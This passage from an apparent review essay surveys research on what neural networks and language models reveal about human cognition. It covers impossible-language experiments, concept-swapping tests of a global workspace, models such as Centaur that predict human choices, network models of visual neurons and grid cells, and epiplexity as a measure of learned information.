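McCoy and colleagues' other argument for limitivism is weaker. The decoder for full stops reconstructed 71% of the complex sentences from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, and 96% from the formula's vectors, although it had never trained on the formula's vectors. They suggest that the formula is a clean version of a structure that the model implements noisily. But the researchers calculate the formula's vectors from the actual sentence, so these vectors can encode words that the model's vector has lost.

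They acknowledge a related limit, that a successful formula may contain more structure than the network does. Several other schemes for binding fillers to roles are special cases of theirs, so they can't tell which one a network uses. They also don't know how networks produce these encodings. A short conventional program could do all of their tasks perfectly, but it couldn't do most of what people do with language.

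Networks' behavior is also less orderly than their encodings. Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly encodings only for the combinations in their training data. If so, their results only partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about whether one can think the rearranged thought without having met it before.

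The results show that a system can learn something close to symbols without having them built in. They don't settle whether children learn symbols, because the language models were trained on far more words than a child hears, and the people who wrote the training text may already have been using symbols.

### Can a model learn an impossible language?

Linguists have a similar dispute about grammar. Noam Chomsky and other *generative* linguists hold that children are born with constraints, often called universal grammar, on what a language can be. Grammatical rules in known languages apply to phrases, which nest inside one another, and no known language has a rule such as "put the negative after the third word". Generative linguists call languages with rules like that *impossible* if children can't learn them.

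*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes one of the earliest experiments on whether people can learn grammatical rules that ignore sentence structure. Researchers taught Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages, both Berber and an invented language called Epun, which included such rules. Neither Christopher nor the control groups could learn them.

In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They and others concluded that we could learn nothing about human language from such models. The only experiment the critics cited was by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had found that recurrent networks could learn to match verbs to subjects even in partly reversed sentences.

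Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on a larger scale in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on more than a dozen altered versions of it, with five training runs for each. Some versions shuffled the words, and others reversed all or part of each sentence. In the subtlest version, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb instead of directly after it, so the model had to count words.

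They measured learning by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. English had the lowest perplexity for most of training, and random shuffles had the highest. Reversed English was much closer to normal English than the shuffles were, and the counting languages were closer still. In a more targeted test, the models predicted the marker better when it came directly after the verb.

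Shuffling every sentence at random adds unpredictability that no learner could remove, so GPT-2's high perplexity on shuffled English isn't evidence of a preference for natural language. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the languages GPT-2 did worse on were simply more complex or random. Reversing each sentence, however, leaves the entropy unchanged, because each reversed sentence corresponds to exactly one normal sentence. A perfect predictor would do equally well on both, so if GPT-2 does worse on reversed English, the cause must be something about GPT-2 or its training.

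Kallini and colleagues think the cause is *information locality*. In real languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, and GPT-2 learns short-range patterns more easily. This would also explain the counting result, because the marker in the English-like version was next to its verb. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the experiment never compared counting rules with rules based on phrases, which is the comparison that matters to generative linguists.

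### Nine languages and bigger models

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more languages. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) also found that GPT-2 learned natural language best, with a final loss of 0.83 compared with 1.81 for reversed text. This is weak evidence because there was only one training run for each language.

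Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a different answer. They applied six alterations to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. For seven of the nine languages, it did no better on the original than on the fully reversed version. Its performance depended much more on the language than on the alteration. Russian and Italian were harder for it than every altered version of the other seven languages.

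Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently and changed some training settings, and they admit that this could explain the disagreement. But they argue that if learning curves reveal a real bias, the bias should still appear under another reasonable set-up. That seems right, and it is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from either experiment.

Size matters as well. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models learn impossible languages much better, and that the gap between these and natural languages narrows, particularly when the alteration preserves all the information in a sentence. The entropy argument predicts this, since a larger model should be closer to a perfect predictor. GPT-2's preference for natural word order, where it exists, may therefore be largely a limitation of small models. (Human memory is limited too, so small models might be the better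 comparison.)

It is also unclear whether people would pass the test. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) cite an experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as accurately as the real one. Generative linguists cite the same experiment because the two versions engaged different brain regions. But if people's learning curves don't separate possible from impossible languages, the same result in a model doesn't show that it differs from people. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to look inside the model.

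### Grammar without the labels

Kallini and colleagues looked inside their counting models with activation patching. They swapped activations between sentences with a singular subject and the same sentences with a plural one, to see which swaps made the model switch to the plural marker. In the early layers, the swap had this effect at the position of the subject. From about the third layer, it had this effect at the last position before the marker, where the model needed the information. The models used the same route whether or not the language had the unnatural counting rule, but the model trained on the English-like version mastered it sooner.

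*From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025), a review of AI models in brain science, treats it as generally accepted that language models represent parts of speech and the relations between words, and that these representations help to cause the models' behaviour. The hundred or so neurons that controlled subject–verb agreement are an example.

A model can apparently use grammar without having the grammatical terms ready to report. The evidence comes from a test of *global workspace theory*, an account of conscious access first proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that mostly work separately. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the processors can use it, and this is the information we can report and reason with.

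Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the concepts that a Claude model is ready to put into words act as a workspace. They looked for five properties: the model can report the workspace's contents, control them when instructed, reason with them, use them in many tasks, and do routine processing without them.

In one experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The concept "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" and asked for the capital, the language or the continent. A symbol should work in all such questions, and the same swap could change all three answers. But over a wider set of concepts, swapping worked in only 76 of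 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

The results for routine processing bear on grammar. Sonnet continued one passage with an adjective, as the syntax required, but the concept "adjective" appeared among those it was ready to express only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. When they replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" as the model processed a Spanish passage, it named a different language and suggested Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author, but it kept writing fluent Spanish. Removing the most active of these concepts reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning to nearly zero at the strongest setting, but hardly affected how well the model judged whether a sentence was acceptable English.

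Gurnee and colleagues found these properties in a small part of the model's activity, which held about 25 concepts at a time and accounted for less than 10% of the variation in activations. They don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture. It has no obviously separate processors, and information passes through its layers once instead of looping back. Their technique only covers concepts that a single token can name. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Theirs is an expert opinion but not a fully independent one, because Dehaene helped to develop the version of the theory that describes the workspace in terms of neurons, and the two exchanged drafts and questions with Anthropic while it was working on the report.

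### What do linguists conclude?

Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023) that models learn grammar from text without a built-in universal grammar, and that linguists should therefore stop assuming children need one. Replies included *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) and *Modern Language Models Refute Nothing*.

Piantadosi's argument succeeds against the claim that nobody could learn grammar from examples alone, but it is weaker against the claim that children couldn't, given how little language they hear. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) agrees that models plausibly undermine strong versions of the first claim. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs* argues that models need many orders of magnitude more language than children do, and that this suggests models lack the constraints people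 are born with. Ziv and colleagues conclude more narrowly from their experiments that GPT-2 doesn't share the human biases, which leaves the case for universal grammar unchanged.

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who also co-wrote the original impossible-language study, are closer to the middle. They accept that learners need biases and that some may be innate, but reject the idea that these biases must be specific to language and rule some grammars out absolutely. A preference for keeping related information close together would help with many tasks besides language, and could make some grammars harder to learn without making any of them impossible. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, supports them and objects to judging models by how well they fit one theory of language. Young children use language well before they can say whether a sentence is grammatical,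 an ability some critics fault models for lacking.

Of these positions, Futrell and Mahowald's fits the experiments best, partly because they claim less than the others do. It would be more convincing if someone could identify the biases. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) proposes finding them by training models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, then varying the models' design and training to see what makes them better at telling the two apart. Researchers would need examples of impossible languages that both sides accept, but linguists have not yet agreed on what makes a language impossible.

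## Do networks that predict people and brains explain them?

The language models in the debate about grammar learned to predict text. Researchers have also trained networks to predict the choices people make in psychology experiments, and have used networks to predict how neurons will respond to a picture. Some of these networks predict better than any existing theory. As Guest and Martin argued, better prediction doesn't show that the networks work as people do. But if the comparison was fair, it does show that the theories leave out something researchers can look for.

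### What theories of gambling had missed

Suppose you can either have £45 for certain or toss a coin for £100. The coin toss is worth £50 on average, which is its *expected value*, but many people would take the £45. To account for such choices, *expected utility theory* replaces each amount with its subjective value. *Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight:

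value of a gamble = Σ *u*(amount) × *w*(probability)

where Σ adds up the possible outcomes. Psychologists and economists have proposed many formulas for *u* and *w*, but they tested them on fairly small sets of gambles.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed 9,831 pairs of gambles, while the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. The pairs came from a collection of 242,879 judgements on 13,006 pairs, described in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

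They began with networks that had the form of an existing theory and could learn only the parts the theory leaves open, such as the shape of *u*. Then they removed the restrictions step by step.

| What the model allows | Pairs where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Subjective amounts (expected utility) | 81.41% |
| Subjective amounts and probabilities (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
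| Anything, including effects of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |
| A mixture of classic theories, chosen according to both gambles | 84.15% |

The curve the network learned for *u* looked much like the ones people had proposed, and predicted choices better than any of them. But predictions improved most when Peterson and colleagues dropped an assumption shared by expected utility and prospect theory, that the value of a gamble doesn't depend on what else is on offer. The amounts in the other gamble mattered most. The researchers also tried 21 other well-known theories, including some that allow for context, and none did better than prospect theory.

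The unrestricted network gives little insight by itself, so the researchers looked for the kinds of problem where it did better than the classic theories. They found two kinds, pairs in which every outcome of one gamble beat every outcome of the other and pairs that set a likely loss against great uncertainty. This led to the mixture in the last row of the table, which has two versions of *u*, one of which counts losses more heavily than gains, and two versions of *w*. The model blends them differently for different pairs, as if people switch strategies depending on the stakes. Psychologists can test that idea, but two small networks still do the blending, so part of the model remains unexplained.

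Theory was still useful, as the theories people had devised tended to beat the networks when there was only as much data as in earlier experiments. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) found that a hybrid of psychological theory and machine learning did better on the large dataset than networks that relied on data alone. Programs can also search for readable formulas directly. In *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), one such program rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory from the same choices. Its best formula was new and compares the gambles by focusing on the advantages of each.

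### Comparing a theory with a network

It may seem odd to check a theory against a network when the real choices are available. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why this can work better. If the noise in the data is random, then on average

(error against the data)² = (error against the truth)² + noise

In a dataset with millions of different questions, a few answers will be far from the truth by chance, so a theory's largest errors will mostly be noise. A network partly smooths out this noise because it also learns from similar questions. Once the network's own errors are small enough compared with the noise, the gap between network and theory is a better guide to what the theory lacks. Agrawal and colleagues call this method of comparing the theory with the network *scientific regret minimisation*, because it counts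 only errors that the theory could have avoided.

They tried it on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should kill. Their starting theory gave each type of character a value, with penalties for swerving and for crossing the road illegally. The theory's prediction was furthest from the data for a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, close to the theory's 12%, so the theory probably wasn't wrong.

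The largest gaps between the theory and the network were more informative. Many came from dilemmas in which the car could hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. The theory added its two penalties together and predicted that most people would let the person die, but most saved the person. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that humans come before animals. After four rounds of such changes, the theory's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's.

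That is a small gain, and the first round mostly recovered contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built in, such as humans against animals and old against young. The later rounds found subtler effects, and Agrawal and colleagues tested three of them in new, preregistered experiments. One was that people favor humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. When the alternative was a dog, participants saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than other humans. Another was that people excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. The researchers found three of the four differences they had predicted for this effect, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they expected none.

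### Strategies in one to four units

A network can also be small enough for researchers to see what it has learned. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks with as few as one unit to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people. In one task, a monkey chose between two options, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30%, and the better option changed without warning.

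Two standard accounts describe how an animal might do this. In *reinforcement learning*, the animal keeps a value for each option and adjusts it after each result. In *Bayesian inference*, it estimates which option is currently better, so getting nothing from one option counts as evidence for the other. A network with a single unit has to summarise everything it uses from the past in one number, the current preference. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how this number changed after each kind of result. For one monkey, failures pushed the preference towards indifference, as in reinforcement learning, rather than towards the other option.

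Other patterns fitted neither account. In a network with two units, the value of an option that had just failed moved towards the value of the other option. For example, if the options were worth 0.6 and 0.4, a failure of the first would pull its value towards 0.4, whereas under the usual theory of forgetting it would decay towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this "drift-to-the-other" rule to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model. The resulting model outperformed the version with normal forgetting and nearly matched the network.

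Ji-An and colleagues also tested the method on simulated animals whose strategies they knew, and the networks recovered those strategies. This makes it less likely that the new patterns are artifacts. But the networks needed a lot of data, typically 500 to 3,000 trials from each animal, before they outperformed the classical models. People usually do far fewer trials, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's data and then trained small networks to imitate its predictions for each person. The best small networks had 5 to 20 units, too many to read from a simple plot, so the researchers had to summarise them with linear approximations. The method works best on simple behaviour, for which psychologists already had fairly good theories.

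### Centaur

Whereas a tiny network predicts one individual in one task, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur to predict people in any experiment that can be described in words. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text to make a dataset, Psych-101, of more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and trained extra weights (0.15% of the total) to predict the participants' choices.

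In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than theories designed for the task. It gave the choices people made an average probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the theories and 56% for the original Llama (these are geometric averages, calculated from the published losses). It also did better than Llama when Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, when they gave it a task with three options instead of two, and when they tested it on logical reasoning, which they had excluded from the training data. Its activations predicted participants' brain scans better than Llama's did, although the difference was tiny for people reading sentences.

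The comparison somewhat favored Centaur over the theories. Binz and colleagues fitted each theory with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person because its input included that person's earlier choices.

Most of the criticism is about what the predictions mean. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because the same method could fit data from any domain, including data that didn't come from humans. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Other critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. Someone who has pressed the left button ten times in a row will probably press it again, and a model can predict this without knowing the task. Two groups reported that Centaur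 kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the past choices, though each tested it on only four experiments.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a machine's output by the process that produces the same output in people. They scored Centaur on a task in which people make two choices in a row and may then receive a reward. It got 0.96 out of 1 for matching human behaviour but only 0.17 for having the mechanisms that theories of human learning require. For example, its weights stay fixed during the task instead of changing after each reward.

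The low score depends on Da Pelo and colleagues' list of mechanisms, which they took from standard theories of reinforcement learning. Results from the tiny networks suggest that those theories are incomplete. Fixed weights don't rule out learning either, because Centaur's activations still change as it reads about each new reward.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five ordinary language models information about the task's rewards, without training them on Psych-101. The best had a loss of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 and better than the specialised theory's 0.61. They estimated the probabilities by asking each model the same question 150 times, so the comparison with Centaur is only approximate. More seriously, when they removed information about the current trial's reward, the losses of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, and guessing would score 0.69. The original result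 may therefore reflect the information they supplied more than how easy it is to match Centaur.

Binz and colleagues claim less than some of the criticism suggests, because they describe turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step. They illustrate that step with scientific regret minimisation. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. An explanation generated by a language model was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices better than this strategy did. When Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly, they found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average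 of the two strategies, which fitted about as well as Centaur. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a network from scratch on their choices. Unlike Agrawal and colleagues, Binz and colleagues didn't report a new experiment to confirm the result.

### What do smaller versions use?

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the shortcut criticism more thoroughly. They trained fourteen models on Psych-101, the largest with a fifth as many weights as Centaur, and then removed parts of the input in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", leaving only the past choices intact, the models did worse than guessing.

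This is good evidence that the models normally use what the participants saw. But the vague prompts were unlike anything in the training data, so besides removing information, they may have disrupted the models' predictions. Oh and Gobet also tested their own models rather than Centaur itself, and because their results are averages, they don't rule out shortcuts in particular experiments.

Model size made little difference within the training experiments. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur if given enough extra trainable weights. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, larger models did clearly better, but only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had never trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet conclude that such models aren't theories of cognition. They recommend using them to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a familiar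 type of experiment, so that theorists can see how much is left to explain.

### Predicting neurons from a network

To compare a network with a brain, researchers usually show a monkey a few thousand pictures while electrodes record how strongly each neuron fires, and run the same pictures through the network. For each neuron, they then fit a linear formula that predicts its firing from the activations in one layer, and test the formula on new pictures. Neurons are noisy, so no model could predict their firing perfectly. If 60% of the variation in a neuron's firing is repeatable and the formula predicts 30% of the variation, it predicts half of what it could.

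In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned to recognise objects without any neural data. Its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in neurons' responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, which was better than earlier models had done. A middle layer best predicted V4, an earlier stage. Across many networks, those that recognised objects better tended to predict the neurons better. This suggested that the neurons may respond as they do because any system that becomes good at recognising objects will develop similar responses.

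In 2023, however, Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues found that the most accurate object-recognition networks had become worse at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex. Colin Conwell and colleagues found that networks with very different designs predicted activity in human visual cortex about equally well, so accurate prediction is weak evidence for any one design.

Some high scores have simpler explanations. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues examined studies in which language models had predicted brain activity during reading and listening. Some researchers had divided their recordings at random into training and test data. Because brain activity changes little from one moment to the next, each test moment closely resembled nearby moments in the training data. With this random split, a simple signal that encoded only which moments were close together predicted brain activity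 better than a language model did. In one popular dataset, Feghhi and colleagues could explain an untrained language model's success by the length of each sentence and its position in the passage.

### The objection from Bowers

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that most of these tests can't show why a network succeeds. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape goes along with its texture, colour and background, so a network that uses texture could predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. Psychologists separate these possibilities by changing one feature at a time. The paper lists many such experiments in which networks behaved unlike people. For example, networks often relied on texture or local details and made little use of how an object's parts fit together.

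The journal published their article with many replies. Tal Golan, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues answered that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, not a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network counts only against that network. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues pointed out that a scientific model of vision should be able to make predictions for any image, and wanted to include psychological experiments in a shared set of tests. Others thought more human-like training would fix many of the failures. Bowers and colleagues agreed that networks will be important in models of vision, but disagreed about how to judge a match.

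Bowers and colleagues have the better argument about evidence, since adding more ordinary photographs won't separate two causes that always occur together. Their opponents are right that the failures of current networks don't discredit the whole approach. The human visual cortex also seems to favour texture, so a network may be a poor model of what a person reports seeing but a better model of an earlier stage of visual processing.

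### The mimic effect

Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that a similarity score can mislead even when the match is not due to chance. They added one pixel to each picture, at a position that gave away the category, and trained a network to classify the pictures. The network learned to rely on the pixel. They chose the positions to mirror the distances between categories in the brain. If the brain represents cats as close to dogs and far from aeroplanes, the pixel for cats can go near the one for dogs and far from the one for aeroplanes. A network that relied on one pixel could then score highly on representational similarity analysis, which compares how far apart two systems represent the same inputs. They called this the *mimic effect*.

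The shuffling test that Gröger and colleagues used wouldn't detect this, because the two systems do arrange the categories alike, though the arrangement has a different cause in each.

Dujmović and colleagues also described a *modulation effect*, in which the score for the same two systems rises or falls with the choice of pictures. One score from one set of pictures may therefore reflect the pictures as much as the systems. Most photographs of cats can't separate two models that both recognise cats, so a better approach is to choose inputs on which the rival models disagree. Golan and colleagues had already done this in 2020, by generating images that two networks classified differently and asking people what they saw.

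### Did grid cells emerge, or did researchers build them in?

When a rat explores a room, some neurons in its entorhinal cortex, called *grid cells*, fire at many places that form a triangular grid. *Place cells*, in the nearby hippocampus, typically fire in only one part of a small room. In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei and, independently, a team led by DeepMind trained networks to track their position from their speed and direction. Both groups found units that fired in grid-like patterns. This suggested that learning to navigate is enough to make a system develop grid cells.

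Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but only a small minority developed anything like grid cells. The result depended heavily on what the network was trained to output. Grids didn't appear when the output was the coordinates of its position, but they did when the network had to reproduce the firing of artificial place cells with a central bump of activity and a ring of reduced activity around it. Real place cells don't generally fire in that pattern, and the width that the researchers chose for the bump determined the spacing of the grid.

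Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted when grids would appear. A bump with a ring around it can be described as a sum of waves, with one wavelength stronger than the others, so a network with limited capacity that has to reproduce many such bumps does best by using waves of that length. If its units can't have negative activity, the best solution in the theory is to add three waves at 60° to one another, which produces a triangular grid.

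So the researchers didn't build in the triangles, but they did choose the wavelength. The theory explains the networks well, and most studies of networks and brains lack an explanation this good. To explain the rat's grid cells, neuroscientists would also need evidence that its brain has something like these targets, and showing that trained networks can have grid cells doesn't provide that evidence.

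### When has prediction led to an explanation?

Prediction has led to explanation most clearly when researchers used a network to find a claim that they could then test without it. The finding about criminals and dogs is an example, because new participants could have contradicted it by treating criminals like everyone else. The drift-to-the-other rule is a slightly weaker example, because it improved an ordinary psychological model only on the kind of data that had suggested the rule.

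Researchers can also look for an explanation by changing what a network can do. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* studied how people work out the path of a hidden ball through a branching maze. Networks trained on the task without restrictions found the best strategy, which people don't use. Limiting how much a network could process at once pushed it towards deciding one branch at a time, and limiting its memory changed how much it relied on reconsidering earlier decisions. The network with all the limits estimated for people matched their behaviour best. This suggests that people use these strategies because of such limits. But the researchers inferred the limits from human behaviour, so the match is only partly independent evidence.

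Networks have let researchers control neurons in the visual system before understanding what those neurons compute. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images that made chosen sites in a monkey's V4 fire more strongly than natural images did. This is a much harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, and the network did well. Still, it doesn't provide a humanly understandable description of what those neurons compute. Serre and Pavlick make a similar point about a newer network trained on recordings from mouse visual cortex. It predicts responses to new kinds of images and in new animals, and its weights contain information about neuron types and connections, but none of this explains how the circuit works.

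Serre and Pavlick give an example from physics, where the laws are known. Networks trained on simulated orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately but failed on related problems, which suggests that they hadn't learned Newton's laws. Researchers have no such laws to check against for the brain, so they need predictions that go beyond the data a network was fitted to. Serre and Pavlick propose one based on language models. Adding a "Spanish" direction to a model's activations can change its response to "good" into "bueno", and the same direction works in other contexts. If human concepts are organised in a similar way, the difference between the brain's responses to a word and to its translation should be roughly the same from one word to the next. Neuroscientists could check this with scans or electrodes.

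## How much information has a network learned?

The networks that learned to predict simulated orbits missed Newton's laws, which are short enough to fit on an index card. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, went roughly the other way, from a short description to a large network. It started with the rules of chess, which take up a few hundred bytes, and a learning algorithm that is also short to describe. It trained by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than any human player. Its trained network has tens of millions of weights. Judging by its play, those weights contain a great deal about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, but by the two standard measures of information, AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

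Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this puzzle in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to introduce another measure, *epiplexity*, which accounts for how much computation an observer can do.

### Two measures that come out near zero

The rules, the algorithm and the seed for the computer's random numbers determine the result of AlphaZero's training. The result therefore has an entropy of zero, like a flip of the two-headed coin, so nothing in the trained network counts as new information.

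The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. The definition doesn't involve probabilities. A million binary digits of π have low complexity, since a short program can calculate them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. AlphaZero's weights make a very long string, but a short program containing the rules of the game and the learning algorithm produces them. There is even a short program for perfect chess, which follows every possible line of play to the end and picks the move that does best against the best replies, though no computer could finish running it.

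Both measures also give high scores to pure noise, from which there is nothing to learn. *Description length* separates the noise from the pattern:

description length = bits to state a model + bits to state the data with the model's help

For coin flips, the description of the model is tiny and the encoded data is long, because no model can shorten it. For a large body of English text, a good model takes many bits to describe but saves even more when encoding the text. Statisticians choose the model with the shortest total length. But if we ignore the computation required, the best model of AlphaZero's games is still the short program that generated them.

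### Adding a time limit

Finzi and colleagues keep the two-part sum but allow only programs that run within a time limit. Each program *P* has to be able to generate datasets and to give a probability *P*(*X*) to any dataset *X*. The best program is the one with the lowest value of

(length of *P* in bits) + (average of log₂(1/*P*(*X*)))

where the average is over the datasets that the source might produce. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. *Time-bounded entropy* is the second term for that program, the part of the data that looks random to an observer with this much time.

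Suppose a dataset is a million bits long and only three programs are any use for describing it:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits still needed for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 1,000 | 900,000 | 901,000 | A minute |
| A trained network | 50,000 | 800,000 | 850,000 | An hour |
| The program that generated the data | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | A century |

The epiplexity is 1,000 bits for an observer with one minute. For an observer with a day, it is 50,000 bits, and another 800,000 bits look random. For an observer with a century, it falls to 2,000 bits, and nothing looks random.

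Chess is similar. An observer who could search every line of play would need only the short program. One who has to move within seconds needs a longer program, such as a trained network, that stores the results of a lot of earlier computing. On this account, the information in AlphaZero's weights came from the thousands of hours of computing used to train them. Finzi and colleagues argue for this plausible explanation by analogy with simpler systems, but they didn't measure how many bits of information AlphaZero itself contains.

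### Three paradoxes

In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation can't create information. Finzi and colleagues call this result a paradox because it holds for an observer with unlimited computing power but misleads everyone else, as in the case of AlphaZero. Pseudorandom number generators are a clearer example. They stretch a short random seed into a long string that has no more entropy than the seed. Without the seed, though, nobody can tell the string from coin flips in a reasonable time. Assuming that secure generators exist, as cryptographers do, Finzi and colleagues prove that the string has close to the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so it looks random to any realistic observer and contains almost nothing that the observer could learn.

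The order of data can affect how easy it is to predict, although another classical result is that order doesn't change how much information the data contains. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard. A file that lists the primes before the product is therefore easier to predict than one that lists the product first, even though both have the same entropy. As a milder example, some language models have trouble with reversed English.

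The last paradox concerns the belief that a model trained to predict data can learn at most the process that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues borrow a counterexample from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. To predict the name the detective reveals at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to work out who did it from the clues, whereas the novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues afterwards.

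They also tested this on sequences of eight symbols, in which a table set the probability of each symbol following another. A small transformer received all, some or none of the table before each sequence. When it received only some, it learned both to look up the probabilities it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the program that generated the data never did. The measured epiplexity was higher in this case than when the transformer received all or none of the table.

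### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their simpler method uses an imagined sender and receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, which takes as many bits as the network's loss on that token. Both then train their networks on the token, which keeps the networks identical, and repeat the process with the next token. By the end, the receiver has all the data and a copy of the trained network.

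To estimate the network's share of the message, the researchers subtract what the same data would have cost using the finished network from the start:

estimate = sum over all tokens of (loss when the token first appeared − final loss)

The estimate of how much a network has learned is the area between its loss curve during training and the curve's final level. Suppose the loss falls evenly from 10 to 4 bits per token over a million tokens. The average loss is 7 bits, so encoding all the tokens during training takes 7 million bits. Encoding them with the finished network would have taken 4 million. The estimate is the difference, 3 million bits, or about 375 kilobytes. If the loss had stayed at 10 because the data were random, the estimate would be zero. It would also be small if the loss had dropped to 4 almost immediately because the pattern was simple.

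This subtraction is a rule of thumb. The sender transmits only data, not weights, and nobody could rebuild the network from those 3 million bits alone. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly justified the subtraction in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They proved that the difference is, on average, at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights, provided the network ends up fitting its training data almost perfectly. Language models that see each token once finish with a loss well above zero, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

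*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous method that uses a teacher network and a student network. The teacher trains on real data, while the student proposes its own training examples and the teacher picks among them. The code records only the teacher's picks, which take few bits when the two networks make nearly the same predictions. Anyone with the list of picks and the student's starting weights can repeat the training and rebuild the student exactly. Estimates from loss curves are typically several times larger than the length of this code, though Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

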